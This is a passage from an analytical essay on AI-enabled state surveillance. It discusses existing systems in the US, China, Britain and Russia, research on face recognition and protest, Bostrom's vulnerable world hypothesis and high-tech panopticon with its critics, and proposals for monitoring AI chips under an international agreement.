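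On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The ruling supports restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that the department had enough evidence to think Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

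Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Both cases concern how the government treated a supplier, and neither ruling settles what the government may do with the records it buys.

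### Systems already in use

Police and security agencies are already using AI, though not yet the kind that Amodei describes. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six systems in six countries, using procurement notices, audits, leaked material and news reports. They chose systems that fitted their subject and looked for features that help authoritarian rule, leaving the study of effective safeguards to later research. Their comparison therefore helps explain how these systems operate, but it can't show how typical they are.

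In the United States, the company Flock Safety runs a network of cameras that read number plates. Sania and colleagues report that it covers more than 6,000 cities and connects to national police databases that are often out of date. Many of the customers are businesses and homeowners' associations, which own what their cameras record and get no legal training in using it. Police officers have to enter a reason for each search, but the reasons are often too vague for an auditor to check. Drivers can see the cameras but not who has searched for their plates. In 2025 the news site 404 Media found searches logged with immigration as the reason, some of which local police had run as favours to federal officers. Little information is public about how the system has been tested, so its error rate is unknown.

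China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform covers Xinjiang, where most of the country's Uyghurs live. It combines medical, biometric and location records with data on phones, electricity use and second-hand car sales. Officials can also enter religious acts, such as giving money to a mosque. The data collection is advanced, but Sania and colleagues cite investigations which found that simple rules, not machine learning, determine who is detained. Residents know they are under surveillance but don't know which of their acts will count against them. The authorities have published no error rate, and one would miss the main problem anyway, because correctly identifying a man who gave money to a mosque would not count as an error.

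British police vans with live face recognition are much better documented. Thirteen forces use them, and the police generally announce deployments and put up signs. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the software used by two forces. At the recommended setting, with 10,000 people on the watchlist, it recognised 89 per cent of the listed people who walked past and raised a false alarm for about one in 6,000 other passers-by. Even at that false alarm rate, more than half of the alerts can be mistakes when few passers-by are on the list. If 60,000 people pass the van and ten of them are listed, the software would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about ten others. Sania and colleagues add that officers have wide discretion over how to use the vans, with little specific regulation.

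City officials have formally dismantled only one of the six systems, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which was meant to pick out welfare applications for fraud checks. Testing showed that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than others. It was also the system with the most publicly available technical information.

### Face recognition and protest

The main statistical study of how AI surveillance affects protest is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Beraja, Kao and colleagues. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and found 28,023 in which police and other security bodies bought from face-recognition companies. One contract specified a system covering at least 30 million people. They matched the contracts with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news media reported between 2014 and 2020.

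After local unrest, security agencies bought more face recognition, mostly in the following quarter. This makes the effect of the technology hard to measure, because the places that buy most of it are also the ones where officials expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people come out on the streets and which no police force controls. In simplified form, their test is:

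unrest = β₁ × favourable weather + β₂ × past AI purchases + β₃ × (favourable weather × past AI purchases) + other factors

The estimate of β₃ is negative, which means that weather that normally brings people out has less effect where the police already own more face recognition. Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, so the result isn't simply due to some cities being richer or more modern.

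The hospital comparison doesn't rule out other explanations for the calming effect. Agencies that bought face recognition also hired fewer police and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, and places with unrest bought more high-resolution cameras. The effect may come from the combination of these changes. News reports could also miss some protests, though the counts were close to those from Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster. Beraja and colleagues don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI, and Minxin Pei argues in *The Sentinel State* (2024) that the country's surveillance depends above all on police organisation and huge numbers of informants.

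They also found that repression helped the companies. Two years after a first security contract that followed unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Many of these products were for commercial customers. The company also became about three times as likely to start exporting.

Unrest can fall because people are afraid to protest or because police stop them, and the count of protests is the same either way. In Moscow there is direct evidence of police stopping people. The metro's face-recognition system, Sfera, was presented to passengers as a convenient way to pay fares. Sania and colleagues report that by 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 residents over protests. Many past demonstrators said that police arrested them before big public holidays, when no protest had begun.

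## Would watching everyone make the world safer?

Debates about surveillance usually concern crime, or terrorism on a scale that societies survive. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a different reason for watching whole populations: a future invention might let a few people devastate civilisation.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one yet, which he puts down to luck.

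The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have kept this secret, because persuading other physicists not to publish would have meant telling them why. Governments couldn't have collected all the glass, metal and batteries either. Even in Bostrom's optimistic version of this history, many cities are destroyed and the police raid homes looking for glass.

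The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three parts:

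- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No global authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary so much that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

His argument for surveillance then runs as follows:

1. Some future technology may make mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups.
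2. Among billions of people, some would use it, and the threat of punishment would not stop them.
3. Once the method is known and the materials are everywhere, nobody can take it out of circulation.
4. The only general protection left is to catch each of these people while they are still preparing, which means watching everyone closely.
5. So the possibility of such a technology is a reason to build up preventive policing.

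Bostrom leaves open whether the first premise will come true. The argument also covers only one kind of danger. If a new weapon rewarded whichever state struck first, or if billions of small polluters were wrecking the climate, the main remedy would be stronger global governance.

Foucault's prisoner disciplines himself because someone may be watching. That possibility won't restrain people in the apocalyptic residual, because they don't mind being caught. To stop them, someone has to actually be watching and reach them in time.

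### The high-tech panopticon

Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted sound and video, and AI works out what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looks suspicious, the feed goes to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only where there are enough other sensors, as in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation.

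AI and human supervisors watch the officers, as Bentham's head keeper was to watch his staff. A footnote suggests that the system could first show an anonymised clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and pass it to the authorities only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigating.

Bostrom supposes that the cost of watching everyone might fall to about $140 per person per year, which he puts at less than 1 per cent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, that comes to about $1.1 trillion, which was under 1 per cent of output adjusted for price differences between countries but slightly over 1 per cent at market exchange rates. The world could afford it, since it spent nearly twice as much on its armed forces that year. But Bostrom assumes the $140 rather than calculating it from the price of equipment and staff. He adds that the system might pay for itself by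 nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Bostrom gave the tag its Orwellian name on purpose, and he doesn't recommend building the system. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a "pro tanto" reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He says little about the drawbacks because he thinks they are already well known, and he doesn't judge whether the benefits outweigh them. Critics often miss that he isn't recommending the system. The online essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* treats the panopticon as his plan. A reader objected to this in the comments, and the essayist partly conceded the point.

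Bostrom puts more emphasis on timing, because a surveillance system would take many years to build, while a blogger could spread a dangerous discovery within days of its publication. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

### Eight million false alarms

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction. The system flags 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else:

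true alarms = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false alarms = 7,999,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 8,000,000

The system flags about 8,000 innocent people for each plotter. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system's ratio is about eighty times higher, so the police couldn't simply arrest everyone it flagged.

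More screening could help a lot. A second check that was equally accurate and made unrelated mistakes would leave about 980 plotters and 8,000 innocent people flagged. A third such check would leave about 970 plotters and eight innocent people. Staffing wouldn't be an obstacle, since 167,000 officers spending ten minutes on each alarm could review all 8 million alarms in one eight-hour day.

In practice the reviewers' mistakes would often be related. A microbiologist who works alone at night and orders unusual cultures will look suspicious to both reviewers for the same reasons. Telling her from a plotter may depend on knowing what she intends, which a camera can't record. No one has footage of hundreds of real plotters with which to train the system or check that it catches 99 per cent of them.

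Further screening also can't recover the ten plotters the first check missed, and after three checks about 30 have got through. If each of them could destroy one city, losing 30 cities would still be far better than losing 1,000. But if any one of them could release a pathogen that kills billions, stopping the other 970 would achieve almost nothing.

### Is the danger real?

The vulnerable world hypothesis may be false. In Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or hacking. He also worried that reasoning from very unlikely extremes leads to bad policy. Bostrom has a good answer to the point about trends, because the danger he describes could arrive with a single discovery. Nobody could have predicted nuclear chain reactions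 from statistics on bombings before 1933. But Bostrom says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident the hypothesis is false. That doesn't give a probability that it is true, and the strength of his reason for surveillance depends on that probability.

Inventions can also protect people from other inventions. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* gives the example of cheap vaccines and better protective equipment, which would limit the harm from a biological attack without putting cameras in people's homes. It also argues that faster progress would bring such defences sooner. This works only if every dangerous invention has a defence that arrives in time. Bostrom thinks some weapons may keep their advantage however far technology advances, and eighty years after Hiroshima there is still no reliable defence against a large nuclear attack.

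The answer also depends on how many people want mass destruction. Most violent groups want something short of it, and governments can sometimes bargain with them. But Bostrom argues that a large enough population will include some people who do want it. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, which would mean over 8,000 people today. That rate is a guess, but the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear and biological weapons.

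Such people also need the means. Bostrom compares two weapons that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, a small nuclear bomb and a pathogen that kills billions. Most cities would probably survive if the bomb were this easy to make, but civilisation probably wouldn't survive if the pathogen were.

For the same reason, he expects little from reducing the number of would-be destroyers. Nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would take. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall in each of the six factors of ten between one and a million (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). Halving the supply of attackers reduces it by only 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the chance of catastrophe falls by 0.3/6, or about five percentage points.

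### Could the watchers be worse?

Whoever controlled the tags could use them to seize power and keep it for good. The economist Bryan Caplan, in a post for Econlib (2005), argued that a totalitarian state lasts only if it can keep finding loyal successors. While freer countries exist, it has to expose those successors to outside influences or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face that choice. In Econlib (2008), Caplan put the chance of a world totalitarian government arising in the next thousand years, and lasting at least a thousand more, at 5 per cent, though he admitted that this involved guesswork. He also warned that people who turn to world government to prevent catastrophes could be preparing the way for a totalitarian one.

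A regime of this kind would have to dominate much of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance and social change. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours calls that "a tall order" in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* and notes that no state has come close. But it sees some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will make it possible. Bostrom's two remedies would remove two of the obstacles, since the tags would expose resistance and a strong enough world authority would end outside competition. Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for domestic mass surveillance because he had a similar fear of what a government could do with such tools.

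Bostrom accepts that a system kept on standby would be "turnkey totalitarianism", but argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a panic. He also suggests designing the system to work only when several independent parties agree. Those parties would struggle, though, to stay independent of a government that could watch them all.

By his definitions, the risk of tyranny also matters more than he suggests. Devastation, as he defines it, could leave 85 per cent of humanity alive and able to rebuild. A tyranny that permanently ruined humanity's prospects would count as an existential catastrophe. Even a small increase in the risk of such a tyranny could outweigh a larger reduction in the risk of devastation.

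Surveillance might also create more plotters. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković uses an example from Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye Wenjie, a young scientist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant share of the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. Harsher policing could therefore produce more plotters, which would then seem to justify even harsher policing.

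A novel is weak evidence, and Ćirković offers no figures. A system that stopped nearly every plotter could cope with a few more, though in the example above, doubling the number of plotters would double the number who escape. Ćirković himself allows that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky enough world.

Useful dissent could suffer as well. Bostrom concedes that people who think everything is on the record may become "more guarded and blandly conventional". The studies of Wikipedia readers and American economists found some such caution under far lighter surveillance. Losing dissent would matter for safety because a government that hears no criticism is slower to discover its mistakes.

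Bostrom's best reply is that his argument supports suppressing only what a very large majority strongly condemns, so protest would be left alone. But the tag would still record protests. He also claims that the system could pay for itself, but this depends on using it against ordinary crime, so it would serve a wider purpose from the start.

Governments, not lone plotters, have carried out the worst mass killings so far. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* lists the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than a tenth of the world's people, and the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's. The essayist expects a world surveillance state to want nuclear weapons and powerful AI so that it can stay in control, and to search for "black balls", technologies that could destroy civilization, while preventing anyone else from developing antidotes.

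Bostrom could answer that no lone plotter has yet had the means to kill on that scale, so we can't learn from history what would happen if one did. Effective global governance might also prevent wars. But he acknowledges that the bloodiest wars depended on governments' power to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, and that stronger control at home could make conflict between states worse. The panopticon could therefore add to the danger if rival states ran it. If one world state ran it, nobody outside could correct that state's mistakes. For now, the risks of tagging everyone seem to outweigh the benefits, though clear evidence of an easy way to destroy cities would change that.

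### Watching less, or watching something else

*In Defense of a Transparent Society* (2008), by the science-fiction writer David Brin, argues that the public should be able to watch the powerful as closely as the powerful watch the public. Brin compares a restaurant with open tables, where diners who stare at their neighbours get caught, with one where paper screens separate the tables and eavesdroppers can listen unseen. He thinks people have more privacy in the open restaurant. Bentham's public inspection was similar, but only the keeper and his staff had to answer to the visitors.

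Brin was answering the security analyst Bruce Schneier, who had argued in *Privacy and Power* (2008) that mutual disclosure fails when one side already has more power. A police officer who sees your identity card can search databases and put you on a watchlist, but seeing the officer's card gives you no comparable power. Schneier wanted more openness from government and less from everyone else. He described a 17-year-old shooting suspect who secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective had denied under oath that the interrogation took place. Prosecutors then offered the suspect seven years instead of 15, and the detective was charged with perjury.

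Brin objected that elites would decide who counted as powerful, and that they have never let anyone take away their ability to watch others. But Schneier is right about the imbalance of power, and in his example openness worked because it exposed the stronger side. Neither approach would do much to stop someone plotting an attack at home, and complete openness would also spread dangerous instructions.

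Another approach is to limit what the watcher learns. While hunting two bank robbers in Arizona and Colorado, the FBI collected more than 150,000 phone numbers from masts near the robberies, looking for one that appeared near several of them. The computer scientists Aaron Segal, Bryan Ford and Joan Feigenbaum later designed a way to find the numbers that appear on several encrypted lists without revealing the others. Bostrom's "structured transparency" combines this kind of restriction with a requirement that several independent parties give permission, so they can check which questions the watcher asks. But the police have to know what they are looking for. They can use a method like this to find a phone that was near all the banks, but not to find out whether anyone is preparing something terrible, because that question is too vague.

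Slowing down dangerous technologies would mean watching laboratories and suppliers. Bostrom suggests having a few closely monitored companies supply synthetic DNA, so that individuals needn't own the machines that make it. He also suggests checking the backgrounds of staff in certain laboratories. He would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, while speeding up protective work such as monitoring outbreaks. Far fewer people would be under surveillance than if everyone were watched, and they would know why and could challenge a regulator's decision.

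*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that a ban on laser enrichment would bind companies such as GE and Hitachi but not North Korea. Ćirković wants researchers to map possible technologies in advance, so that governments know which to avoid. A detailed map would bring back Szilard's problem, because plotters could read it too.

Arms control already works by watching dangerous equipment. Ray Nayler, a novelist who works on nuclear risk reduction for the US government, said at a 2025 science-fiction convention in Seattle that "surveillance of power is what arms control is" (Cosmic Log, *How watching the watchers could help stop Big Brother*, 2025).

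Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably cause human extinction. Under their proposal, a coalition led by the United States and China would track AI chips and ban anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

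Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one. A small private cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily, but would struggle to reach the banned scale. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors might jointly monitor a data centre's entrances to stop anyone from smuggling chips out, and point cameras at the chips to catch tampering.

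Chips suit this treatment because they are expensive and specialised, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. The United States and China would each verify the other's compliance independently, but countries outside the governing council would have much less influence. The proposal wouldn't stop someone from making a pathogen without training a large model. Better algorithms would let people do more with the same chips, so Scher and colleagues would also restrict some AI research and enforce the restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. They admit that the agreement carries some authoritarian risk, but they think the present course carries more. The agreement would still involve watching people, but mainly AI researchers and chip owners.
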